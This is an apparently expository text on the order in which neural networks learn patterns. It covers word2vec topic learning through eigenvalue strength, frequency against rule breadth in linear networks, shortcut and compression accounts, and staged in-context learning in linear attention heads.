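M* measures how far the co-occurrence of two words deviates from independence, relative to the average of the actual and expected values. It is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that do so three times as often, and it stays between −2 and 2. The PMI nearly equals M* for small deviations (1.10 at three times chance) but falls to minus infinity for two words that never occur together. A least-squares fit to the PMI therefore wastes much of its capacity on pairs that rarely co-occur.

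If Gᵢⱼ is the same for every pair, the loss is the squared distance between M* and WWᵀ, where each row of W is one word's embedding and WWᵀ contains all their inner products. Training then amounts to factorising M*, which is the same problem as training a two-layer linear network with white inputs, with M* in place of the input-output covariance.

### When the network learns each topic

Because M* is symmetric, each mode has the same input and output direction, which is an eigenvector of M*. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word in the vocabulary. Words with large numbers of the same sign tend to occur near one another, so an eigenvector often corresponds to a topic. The eigenvalue λ measures the topic's strength.

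Let sₖ be the size of the embeddings along topic k, so that the topic's strength in WWᵀ is a = sₖ². Gradient flow gives da/dt = a(λₖ − a), which has the same S-shaped solution as the modes of the animals and plants. The topic reaches half its final strength at time

τₖ = (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/sₖ²(0)),

where sₖ(0) is the initial size.

Suppose that 200 words occur near one another 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, that another 50 do so three times as often as chance, and that M* is close to zero elsewhere. The first group forms a block of M* with entries of 0.4 and an eigenvalue of 200 × 0.4 = 80. The second group's block has entries of 1 and an eigenvalue of 50. The network therefore learns the large, loosely connected topic before the small, tight one. If both start at size 0.1, the half-way times are 0.11 and 0.17, and the second topic is 18 percent complete when the first reaches 90 percent.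 If they start at 10⁻¹², the half-way times are 0.75 and 1.18, and the two periods of learning have practically no overlap.

The formula assumes that the embeddings start out pointing along the top eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues argue that tiny random embeddings turn towards these eigenvectors before they grow noticeably, as in the linear networks described earlier, so the formula still applies. They call this a derivation and leave a full proof to future work. The derivation assumes nothing about the text, and it holds even if the embeddings have far fewer dimensions than M* has modes. Training then adds one topic at a time until all the embedding dimensions are used.

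### What the reweighting removes

In the example, the learning times do not depend on how often the 250 words occur, because Gᵢⱼ is required to be constant. Karkada and colleagues meet this requirement by setting Ψᵢⱼ = 1/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ), which offsets the larger number of training examples for frequent pairs by giving each example less weight.

Without this reweighting, Ψᵢⱼ is 1 for every pair. Near zero, the x² term is negligible, and the embeddings grow fastest along the strongest eigenvector of Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ. This matrix is the ordinary covariance between neighbouring words in one-hot code, and its entries depend heavily on word frequency. Two words that each make up 0.01 percent of the text and occur together three times as often as chance predicts have an entry of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If one word makes up 5 percent of the text, another makes up 1 percent, and they occur together just 5 percent more often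 than chance predicts, their entry is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, over a thousand times larger. Very frequent words would therefore dominate the first stage, even if their neighbours revealed little about them.

After that first stage, there is no general formula for the order. The target is still M*, but an error on a frequent pair adds more to the loss than an error on a rare one. Levy and Goldberg had already pointed out that word2vec's own loss has this property. Factorising a matrix with arbitrary weights is computationally hard, and Karkada and colleagues could find the final embeddings only in the special case where Gᵢⱼ is the product of two numbers, one for each word.

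Real word2vec also reduces the influence of frequency, but less completely. It randomly discards occurrences of very common words. Under the original formula, it keeps about 16 percent of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5 percent of the text, and every occurrence of any word below about 0.26 percent. It also draws negative examples from a flattened frequency distribution. Karkada and colleagues speculate that these adjustments do for text what whitening does for images. That would explain why a theory that requires white inputs works here.

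A word such as "the" occurs near most other words roughly as often as its frequency predicts, so its entries in M* should be small. It is the most common word in English, but it does not form an early topic. In ordinary language-model training, which has no such reweighting, the embeddings of the 100 most frequent words settle first, although each occurrence of a rare word changes that word's embedding more (*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, 2025).

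Reweighting can also change the order in which classifiers learn features. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) derives how reweighting changes the relative speeds at which a simplified network learns the features of majority and minority classes.

### Training on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues took the English Wikipedia of November 2023 and dropped all articles shorter than 500 words, which left 1.58 million articles with 2 billion words. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words as the vocabulary, gave each a 200-dimensional embedding, and counted words as neighbours within a window of 32. They trained both word2vec and the approximation on this text with SGD.

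The words closest to the principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, indicate what the embeddings had learned. In both models, the first component corresponded to biography, with names such as "jones", "david" and "frank", the second to government ("council", "republic", "appointed") and the third to geography ("adjacent", "located", "road"), all common subjects on Wikipedia. Later components still had recognisable themes at first, including warfare, but the hundredth had no clear theme.

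The main test of the order was how the embeddings grew along each component. Karkada and colleagues trained both word2vec and the approximation from word2vec's standard starting weights, about 0.1 in size along each component, and from much smaller ones of about 10⁻¹². The theory assumes vanishing initial weights and gradient flow on the full data, whereas the runs used small batches and finite steps. Even so, the approximation's measured curves agreed closely with the predictions, including their absolute timing. Word2vec itself matched the predictions only qualitatively.

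The finished embeddings were also similar in quality. The standard test is to complete an analogy, such as "man is to woman as king is to …", with the word whose embedding is closest to king − man + woman. Two other tests compare the similarity of two words' embeddings with human judgements of how related the words are. The last three rows in the table below use the best rank-200 fit to the given matrix instead of training by gradient descent. "Positive PMI" is the PMI with all negative values set to zero.

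| Embeddings | Analogies solved | Correlation with human ratings, MEN | Correlation with human ratings, WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Approximation of word2vec | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Factorisation of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorisation of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorisation of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The analogy scores are good evidence that M* is the right target, since the closest older method, factorising positive PMI, scores 15.7 percentage points lower. The two methods score almost the same on the similarity tests. The growth curves are the relevant evidence for the order of learning, which none of these scores measures.

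### Differences from real word2vec

A model with tied weights has only one set of embeddings, W, and WWᵀ cannot have negative eigenvalues. In the Wikipedia data, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues of M* are zero or positive, so such a model could never learn the other 5,205 modes, whose eigenvalues are negative. This did not matter with 200 dimensions, because the 200 strongest positive modes used all of them, but it would in a model with several thousand dimensions.

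The components of real word2vec also match the eigenvectors of M* less closely than the approximation's do. They mix somewhat, and their order shifts slightly. For example, the warfare topic is the eleventh component in word2vec and the tenth in the approximation. So the prediction that each step adds exactly one topic holds only approximately for word2vec.

A more basic limit is that the model is bilinear. The score for a pair of words depends only on a product of their embeddings, not on the rest of the sentence. The model can learn that "bank" often occurs near "river" and near "loan", but not which sense of "bank" fits a given sentence. Next-token prediction requires statistics of sequences much longer than two words.

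### Attributes and combinations of attributes

Unlike topics, analogies such as the one with "king" do not correspond to single eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues examined the differences between the embeddings of paired words, such as "man" and "woman". A few of the strongest eigenvectors accounted for most of what the differences within a category had in common. As the model added more eigenvectors, this shared part first became clearer and then became harder to distinguish from noise. More training can therefore make some of these relations less clear.

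In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain the early part of this with a model in which each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine. Each attribute independently affects which words occur together. When both values of every attribute are equally common, the matrix of ratios Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ has one eigenvector for each attribute and one for each combination of attributes. Each attribute has a strength between 0 and 1, and the strength of a combination is the product of the strengths of its attributes.

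A combination is therefore never stronger than any of its attributes, so a network that factorised this matrix would learn "royal" and "feminine" before their combination. It would not always learn simpler patterns first, however. If three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the combination of the first two has a strength of 0.72 and is learned before the third attribute. Taking the logarithm of the ratios, which gives the PMI, removes the combinations from the model. On Wikipedia, too, embeddings made from the logarithm solved more analogies than those made from the ratios.

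A mode can remain even if the most obvious word pairs behind it are missing. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives the months of the year as an example. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the time between them, and their embeddings form a circle. The circle remained at moderate embedding dimensions after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words also vary with the season, and together they give the mode its strength, so the frequency of any one word pair is a poor guide to what the network learns.

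### Hierarchies in the same matrix

This section returns to the example of animals and plants, but without a supplied table of their properties. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) compared M* with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. They found that the average value of M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy.

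They proved two results for a regular tree with two branches at each fork, assuming that M* depends only on this distance, is always positive and falls as the distance grows. The strongest eigenvector has the same sign for every word. Among the eigenvectors that contrast the two branches at a fork, the leading one for a higher fork is at least as strong as the leading one for a lower fork.

One of their examples has seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. They fitted M* with 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between two words. A network trained on this idealised matrix alone, with every mode starting at a strength of 0.001, would learn its leading modes at these times:

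| Mode | Eigenvalue | Half-way time |
|---|---|---|
| what all seven words share | 3.47 | 2.35 |
| animals against plants | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| bird against fish | 1.80 | 4.16 |
| flower against tree | 1.80 | 4.16 |

This is the same sequence as in the table of properties, but here it comes only from which words occur near one another.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. The leading eigenvectors of the word2vec-style embeddings matched the predicted ones clearly better than with shuffled words. They computed these embeddings by factorising M* directly, so the test concerns the strength of the modes, not the order in which they are learned during training. They also analysed each tree separately, whereas training on the whole vocabulary follows the eigenvectors of the full matrix, which can mix a contrast such as bird against fish with many others.

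The same pattern appeared in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses to score possible next words. Nava and Wyart conclude that a language model can develop hierarchical structure without a mechanism specific to hierarchies, because pairwise word statistics can produce it. They excluded words with several meanings from the analysis and do not extend the theory to the training of transformers.

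## A frequent exception against a broad rule

With its reweighted loss, word2vec learns topics in an order that does not depend on how often their words occur. A small data set that varies both frequency and the number of items sharing a pattern shows how the two combine. The linear theory predicts the order in which a network learns these patterns.

### One fact and one rule

As with the animals and plants, each item has its own input unit, but now the items occur with different probabilities. One item, the exception, makes up 20 percent of the examples and has a single property that no other item has. The rule is that sixteen other items, each making up 2.5 percent of the examples, share the same four properties. The remaining 40 percent of the examples are items with no properties.

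In general, let n items of probability p share m properties of size c, with no overlap with the rest of the data. Their block of the input-output covariance then has entries of pc instead of 1, so its strength is pc times that of a block of ones:

s = pc√(nm).

With c = 1, the exception has strength s = 0.2 × √1 = 0.2, and the rule has s = 0.025 × √(16 × 4) = 0.2. Both therefore grow at the same rate, 2s/τ, while they are small. Doubling p doubles s, and so does quadrupling n. If the rule covered only four items, its strength would be 0.1.

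The exception and the rule grow at the same rate, but the exception is learned slightly sooner because its final strength is lower. The inputs are no longer white, since the average square of each input unit is the probability p of its item. The equation for inputs of unequal variance therefore applies, with δ = p, and each mode ends at s/p, which is 1 for the exception and 8 for the rule. From a starting strength of 0.001, the exception is half learned at 17.3τ and the rule at 22.5τ, where τ counts single examples, not passes through the data, because the covariance is now an average. The gap of 5.2τ is the same for any small starting strength, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the learning time as the initial weights shrink. From 10⁻¹², the times are 69.1τ and 74.3τ.

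Simple counts give conflicting predictions for this data set. The exception occurs eight times as often as any one item of the rule, but the rule applies to twice as many examples as the exception.

In a one-layer network, each item's weights approach their final values at a rate equal to the item's probability. The exception is therefore half learned at 3.5τ and the rule at 27.7τ, however many items and properties the rule covers. Frequency alone explains this order, whereas in a two-layer network the number of items and properties that share the rule also affects how fast it is learned.

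Very wide linear networks can behave in much the same way, because their weights barely move. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied such networks on data that fall into clusters. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and the spread within clusters is small, the network learns each cluster at a speed proportional to the cluster's share of the data times the squared distance of its centre from zero. A cluster with 5 percent of the data is then learned as fast as one with 20 percent if its centre is twice as far from zero, so even in this regime frequency alone doesn't set the speed.

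### The same frequencies with different structure

With the formula, we can change the structure of a data set while keeping every frequency fixed. Suppose a data set has sixteen items, each with probability p = 1/16, and sixteen properties that are each +1 or −1 for every item. Each of the 256 item-property pairs then occurs with probability p, whatever the signs.

If every item has the same list of signs or its exact opposite, the table has rank one, and its single mode has strength p√256 = 16p. If the items' lists are mutually orthogonal, meaning any two agree on eight properties and differ on eight, the table has sixteen modes of strength 4p. An intermediate table has four groups of four identical items, and lists from different groups are orthogonal.

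| Structure | Modes | Strength of each | Half-way, two layers | Half-way, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one list, or its opposite | 1 | 16p = 1 | 4.8τ | 11.1τ |
| four orthogonal lists | 4 | 8p = 0.5 | 9.0τ | 11.1τ |
| sixteen orthogonal lists | 16 | 4p = 0.25 | 16.6τ | 11.1τ |

The squared strengths add up to 256p² in all three tables. In the two-layer network, shared structure speeds up learning because it concentrates this fixed total in fewer modes.

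### What the formula settles

In these data sets, frequency raises s through p, and simplicity, in the sense of many items and properties sharing a mode, raises s through n and m. The growth rate depends only on s, so once s is known, there is no need to choose between the two explanations, though they correspond to different changes in the data. When a frequent fact competes with a broad rule, the formula predicts which is learned first, apart from the logarithm.

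This answers part of the question that Biderman and colleagues left open, whether networks are biased only towards patterns that occur often. If a pattern is one item paired with one property, frequency does not predict the order, since all three tables contain every pair equally often. Frequency does predict the order if a pattern is a whole list of signs or its opposite, because the rank-one table has a list that occurs in every example, while each list in the orthogonal table occurs in one example out of sixteen. But this sixteenfold difference in frequency overstates the difference in strength, which is only fourfold because the network has to connect sixteen separate inputs to the shared list.

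For the same reason, covering more items strengthens a rule only if it adds examples. If a rule's total share of the data is fixed at P = np, its strength is Pc√(m/n), which falls as n grows. The sixteen items of the rule above make up 40 percent of the data, and the rule's strength is 0.2. A single item with the same share and four properties would have a strength of 0.8.

The formula also assumes that the items of a rule are equally common. Suppose one of the sixteen items made up 25 percent of the data and the other fifteen 1 percent each, again 40 percent in total. The strength would rise to 0.51, but the early mode would mostly describe the common item, whose outputs would at first be 25 times as large as those of the others. The network would therefore seem to learn the rule early when it had learned the correct output for only one item.

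Saxe and colleagues also extend their measure of coherence beyond categories hidden in noise by equating it with mode strength. "Dogs" seems a more coherent category than "things that are red and cannot swim", but such judgements tend to be circular, because choosing the members requires knowing which properties matter, and choosing the properties requires knowing the members. The decomposition finds the members and the relevant properties together, from the data alone.

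### Random signs

One objection is that a strong mode need not be simple in any ordinary sense. A rank-one table with random signs has the same strength, 16p, as a table of all +1s, so the network learns both equally fast. But describing the random table takes 31 bits, one for each sign in its two lists, minus one because flipping every sign in both lists gives the same table.

The orthogonal table strengthens the objection. One way to build it is to number the items and the properties from 0 to 15 in binary. An entry is −1 if its item and property numbers share a 1 in an odd number of places, and +1 otherwise. This description is very short, but the network takes more than three times as long to learn this table as one with 31 random bits.

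Low rank does limit description length, which partly answers the objection. A table of 256 independent random signs needs 256 bits, and its strongest mode averages only about 7p, so a rank-one table is much simpler than a typical one. But a table with a short description can still have high rank, and the network responds to rank. The two explanations therefore merge if simplicity means low rank, but not if it means short description length.

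Something like rank may also matter in practice. Biderman and colleagues point to OpenFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, which seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another. Its early predictions are roughly the best projections of its final prediction onto fewer dimensions. They ask which theory of simplicity, if any, this supports. Rank fits best of the definitions discussed here, but OpenFold is far from linear, so the resemblance does not show that the results for linear networks explain its behavior.

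### The same rule in a different code

The separate input units in these examples favour the exception. Suppose the sixteen items of the rule share an additional input unit, which is 1 for each of them and 0 for everything else. The properties and all the frequencies stay the same, but the strength of the rule rises by a factor of √17, from 0.20 to 0.82. The rule is then half learned at 4.6τ, before the exception at 17.3τ. Part of the gain comes from the items' longer input vectors, but the rule is still half learned at 6.8τ when these are rescaled to length one.

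So the order of learning can reverse even when the network must learn the same things at the same frequencies. As the objection says, breadth and simplicity are not properties of a rule by itself. But frequency and simplicity both still act through s, which is calculated from the inputs as the network receives them, so the objection doesn't separate the two again.

A task from psychology shows how much depends on the code. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". Three features with two values each gave eight different bugs. One feature determined the answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions with the opposite answer.

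Writing the features and the answer as ±1, with the exceptions at x₂ = x₃ = 1, the correct answer is

y = ½(x₁ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

If all eight bugs are equally common, the first feature has a covariance of 0.5 with the answer, and the other two have none. A linear network would learn the rule but never the exceptions. If each bug had its own input unit instead, the eight answers would form a single mode, because there is only one output. A linear network would then learn the rule and the exceptions at the same time.

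Rubruck and colleagues trained networks with 32 ReLUs on the ±1 code, starting from small weights. Each network saw the same sequence of 240 bugs as one of the 207 participants. Both people and networks tended to learn the rule first. When rule and exception bugs were mixed throughout, people were correct on only 44 percent of the exceptions in the first block of 48 trials. This is below chance, which suggests that people were applying the rule to the exceptions. By the third block, 48 percent of people were following the rule alone and 25 percent were following the rule with its exceptions.

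In other groups, the share of exceptions rose from 0 to 50 percent during training or fell from 50 percent to 0, but every bug still appeared equally often in total. In the final test, 65 percent of people followed the rule with its exceptions when the exceptions had come late, 44 percent when they had been mixed in throughout, and 19 percent when they had come early. The networks' figures were 51, 41 and 29 percent. Total frequency therefore does not determine the outcome if the proportions change during training. With 50 percent exceptions, the covariance between the first feature and the answer is zero, so the data do not favour the rule. The researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match human accuracy, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

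### Reliability against availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) vary how strongly each feature is encoded in the input. Their examples have a label of ±1 and two features. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The researchers multiply each feature by an amplification factor α and add it to a 100-dimensional input along its own direction. Amplification doesn't change a feature's predictivity, so it can define "availability" without reference to learning.

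Trained ReLU networks could rely more on a heavily amplified feature than on a more predictive one, and this tendency was stronger in deeper networks. In one setting, the amplified feature had a predictivity of 0.85, compared with 0.9 for the other feature, but its amplification factor was 64 times as large. Similarly, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the colour of a large object than on that of a small one, even when the small object's colour was more predictive.

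Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer ReLU networks, using an approximate formula and assuming little spread within each class. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger αμ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ is its average product with the label. This quantity is the covariance between the label and the amplified feature, so predictivity and availability also combine in one number here. For predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than 1.24 times the other's.

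Linear networks, by contrast, showed little bias, and the corresponding theorem predicts none. This is consistent with amplification speeding up learning in linear networks, because the bias was measured after training. Early in training from small weights, a linear network's output weights the two features in proportion to α²μ, which favours the amplified one even more strongly, but the input covariance later corrects this. A feature can be learned first without dominating the final solution, as x₃ was in the regression with three inputs.

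### Patterns without covariance

The formula cannot predict a learning time for a pattern that has zero covariance with each individual input, such as a product of balanced bits. Experiments that cross this kind of difficulty with reliability or frequency therefore test the merger in cases where the linear theory cannot support it.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) asked how a feature's difficulty interacts with its strength, as Saxe and colleagues define it. They trained five-layer networks on 32 input bits. Half the bits encoded an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other half encoded a hard feature that had no linear relation to the inputs and required combining bits, as in x₁x₂. The hard feature matched the label in 90 percent of cases, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

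The network already relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one when the easy feature matched the label in 80 percent of cases, but it relied on the hard feature when the easy one was barely predictive. In a nonlinear network too, then, ease can compensate for lower reliability, and reliability for difficulty. But covariance with single inputs cannot measure both on one scale, because it is zero for the hard feature no matter how reliable that feature is.

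These networks had one output, so the two features competed to predict it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gave each feature its own output. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but it eventually computed both perfectly.

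They then also varied frequency, using two features of each kind, one present in 50 percent of the examples and the other in 10 percent. At equal difficulty, the rarer feature accounted for less of the variation in the last hidden layer. The researchers attribute this to frequent features receiving more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier. The linear theory offers a similar reason for the easy features. With means subtracted, the covariance between the bit and its label is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. For the hard features, this covariance is zero at both frequencies if the examples are otherwise balanced, so frequency must act through some other quantity.

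Variation in the hidden layer is only an indirect sign of when the network learned something. Lampinen and colleagues checked this by training the network on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easy one still accounted for more of the variation. When they also counted variation due to any combination of the four relevant bits, the gap disappeared. A network can compute a hard feature in several ways, so part of the feature's representation is spread over intermediate steps.

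Rules and exceptions can also interfere with each other in nonlinear networks. The data set at the start of this section prevents this by giving them separate items and properties. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) describes networks that move towards the correct answer for an exception, then fall back towards the rule before recovering. In one case, a measure of how far the network had moved towards the exceptional answer dropped from 0.768 to 0.412 before rising again. With a different rule and the same exceptions, the drop was only 0.005, so the frequency of the exceptions was not enough to predict how the network would learn them.

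### Compression as a rival account

An alternative theory uses description length, the definition of simplicity that the linear theory does not support. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat a network as if it were choosing the shortest message that conveys the labels of N examples to someone who has the inputs. The message's length is the number of bits needed to describe a predictor, plus N times the average number of extra bits per label that its errors require.

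Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits to encode each label, while an accurate rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no extra bits. The shortcut gives the shorter total encoding for up to 900/0.3 = 3,000 examples, after which the rule does.

This account also combines frequency and simplicity, but into a different quantity. If a pattern takes L bits to describe, applies to a fraction p of N examples and saves b bits each time, including it shortens the total description once Npb exceeds L. The ranking then depends on pb/L, so a complicated pattern can make up for its complexity by being frequent, even if it has no covariance with any single input.

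Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training a small network to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. In one set-up, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave it 75 percent of the time. The network relied on colour when it had few training examples and on shape when it had many. In another, shape was right 85 percent of the time, and the network could do better only by memorising up to 100 small watermarks that revealed what the colours meant. It relied on shape at intermediate data sizes and on the watermarks at large ones. Across variations in reliability and in the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

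This is strong evidence within these tasks, but it isn't about the order of learning in a single run, because N is the data set size and the researchers trained a new network at each size until it stopped improving.

Their measure of L is also partly circular. The shortest description of a predictor is not computable, so they train a network on data in which only one feature is informative and add up its excess errors on new examples until it has learned that feature. This defines a simple feature as one that such networks learn from few examples. Measurements on each feature alone still correctly predicted the point at which a network with access to both would switch, but they cannot explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

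The three tables of signs show that measured description length differs from learning time. When each item has its own input unit, a network started near zero can predict almost nothing about an item it has never seen, but once trained on that item, it predicts all sixteen properties correctly. This holds for all three tables, so their excess errors on new examples, and therefore their measured description lengths, are practically the same. However, a two-layer linear network needs more than three times as many training steps for the orthogonal table as for the rank-one table.

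## Linear attention learning regression from examples in its input

In the cases so far, training stores one fixed relation between inputs and outputs in the weights. A language model can also learn a new relation from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) works out how a simple model acquires this ability during training.

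Each prompt in the task contains N examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and a query input x_q whose output the model has to predict. Every output in a prompt follows the same linear rule, y = w·x. Each prompt has a new random w, so memorising any one rule doesn't help. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with D entries and covariance matrix Λ. The eigenvectors of Λ are the principal components of the inputs, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its component.

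### Attention without softmax

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in the input. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each position by the inner product of that position's key with the current query, then adds up the values, weighted by their scores. Before this sum, standard attention applies the softmax function to the scores, which makes them positive and add up to one. Linear attention omits the softmax, but its output is still a nonlinear function of the input.

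For the regression task, one head's prediction reduces to

ŷ = v × (average over the examples of yₙ(k·xₙ)(q·x_q)),

where the vectors k and q are the head's key and query weights and the number v is its value weight. The predictions of all heads add up. Let β be the average of yₙxₙ, which is the input-output covariance within the prompt. The model then computes βᵀMx_q, where M is the sum of vkqᵀ over the heads.

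In a long prompt, β is close to Λw, so the correct answer, w·x_q, is approximately βᵀΛ⁻¹x_q. The model therefore has to learn M = Λ⁻¹, which is the same for every prompt, while the information about w comes from the prompt through β.

### Merged keys and queries

Theorists often replace the key and query weights of each head with a single matrix U, so that the prediction is the sum of vβᵀUx_q over the heads. This is linear in the D² products of an entry of β with an entry of x_q. With those products as inputs, the model is exactly a two-layer linear network with one output. It has only one mode, so its loss drops once, after a plateau that lasts about

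τ ln(1/ε)/‖Λ²‖,

where ε is the initial size of the weights and ‖Λ²‖ is the square root of the sum of all λ⁴.

The model can learn components at different paces even when the loss drops only once. During the plateau, the weights turn towards Λ², and they rotate towards Λ⁻¹ only later. If two eigenvalues are 0.4 and 0.1, Λ² gives the first component 16 times the weight of the second, while Λ⁻¹ gives it a quarter of the weight.

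Frequency matters in this model if a rule recurs. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues used the same rule w in a fixed share of the prompts, the model also memorised that rule. The larger the share, the lower the training loss was just after the first drop.

### Separate keys and queries

Practical transformers have separate key and query weights. If each head has one key vector and one query vector, it can contribute only a rank-one matrix to M, so the model needs at least D heads to represent the same functions as the merged version. With that many heads, training ends at the same solution, but the loss falls in several steps instead of one. The researchers saw the same difference between the two versions when they put the softmax back.

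In the separate version, the gradient can vanish at 2ᴰ functions, one for each subset of the principal components. Training that starts from small random weights visits only D + 1 of them. It begins with no components, then adds the one with the largest eigenvalue, then the next largest, and so on.

In the main experiment, the inputs had four components with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the prompts had 31 examples, and the model had four heads. The theory predicts these losses:

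| Components learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| first | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| first two | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| first three | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| all four | 0.14 | 0 |

In six runs with different random initial weights, the plateaus closely matched the predicted values. At each drop, the key weights of one more head aligned with the next component.

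Exact least squares would make no error here, since 31 noiseless examples are more than enough to determine four numbers. The model still makes an error at the end because it uses the same matrix M for every prompt, while the covariance of the inputs in any one prompt differs slightly from Λ.

At each plateau, the model approximately carries out principal component regression, which fits the rule using only the components with the most variance. Suppose the four components are the entries of x, in order of decreasing variance, the rule is w = (1, 2, −1, 3) and the query is (1, 1, 1, 1). The correct answer is 5. With a long prompt, the model would predict 0 at the start of training, then 1, 3, 2 and finally 5. At every stage after the first, it infers the rule from the prompt, using one more direction each time.

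### One equation for each head

While all weights are small, gradient flow for one head is approximately

τ dv/dt = kᵀΛ²q,  τ dk/dt = vΛ²q,  τ dq/dt = vΛ²k.

The matrix Λ² plays the same role here as the input-output covariance does in a linear network. One factor of Λ comes from the examples and the other from the query. When v is positive, the parts of k and q along a component with eigenvalue λ grow at the rate vλ²/τ, so both vectors turn towards the component with the largest eigenvalue.

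Gradient flow also keeps the lengths of k and q and the size of v nearly equal if they all start small. Zhang, Singh and colleagues therefore assumed that the growing head has k = q = ve, where e is the direction of the next component, and that the other heads stay as they are. This leaves a single equation,

τ dv/dt = λ²v² − cλ³v⁵, with c = 1 + (1 + T/λ)/N,

where T is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The length of the prompt appears only in c, so it affects the final value of v but not the early growth.

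The head contributes a = v³ to M along its component. In terms of a, the equation becomes

τ da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(λ² − cλ³a).

This has the same form as the equation for a mode of strength λ² in a three-layer linear network. So far, the linear theory seems to apply here, with the squared eigenvalue as the strength.

The v⁵ term is negligible during a plateau, and solving the equation without it gives a plateau length of about τ/(λ²v₀), where v₀ is the head's value weight when the plateau begins. If v₀ were 0.05 each time, the four plateaus in the experiment would last 125τ, 222τ, 500τ and 2,000τ. In practice v₀ also depends on how much the head grew during the earlier plateaus, which is why the timing of the later drops varied more from run to run.

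Numerical solutions of the equation closely matched the value weights in the simulation. The researchers assumed the form k = q = ve and supported it with an analysis of the early growth and with simulations, but they did not prove that training always follows it.

Making the initial weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by a fixed amount in the merged version of the model, but makes the first plateau about ten times as long in the separate version. The researchers could therefore test initial scales down to 10⁻⁶ with merged weights, but stopped at 0.02 with separate weights. At the largest scales they tried, both versions learned without plateaus.

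### Why the heads separate

The linear theory predicts that components with equal eigenvalues are learned together. But when Zhang, Singh and colleagues used eigenvalues of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, the loss still plateaued between two equal components in some runs, though not all, so unequal eigenvalues cannot be the only cause of the steps.

In the later paper that introduced effective units, Zhang and colleagues attribute these plateaus to differences between the heads. A head's output is its value weight times a quadratic function of its key and query weights, so how fast a head grows depends on its current size. As with the quadratic units described earlier, the simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², under which a small lead grows into a large one.

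The leading head gets further ahead when the weights start closer to zero. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.009, the second is at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. If both start a hundred times closer to zero, the second is at about 0.0009. If the heads instead grew exponentially at equal rates, the second would be at 0.9 in either case.

Zhang and colleagues derive the same result for the full set of weights in a network with quadratic units, using the simplified equations near zero. When one unit reaches order one, the others are still of order ε, the initial scale. This holds however close the strengths in the data are, unlike in a linear network. They extend the argument to later plateaus only informally.

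In attention, each head has its own v, k and q, so as a head grows, it speeds up its own growth and outpaces the others. A three-layer linear network also multiplies three weights, but its hidden units don't separate in this way. Its middle layer connects every unit to every other, so the units share weights and speed up together.

### Equal strengths and more heads

Equal strengths in the data remove the later plateaus in a linear network but only shorten them in linear attention, as in other quadratic units. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear network of 100 hidden units and an attention model of 25 heads on data with three strengths in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, and then on data with three equal strengths. In another run, a model with ten heads and two-dimensional white inputs still had a clear plateau between its two drops in loss.

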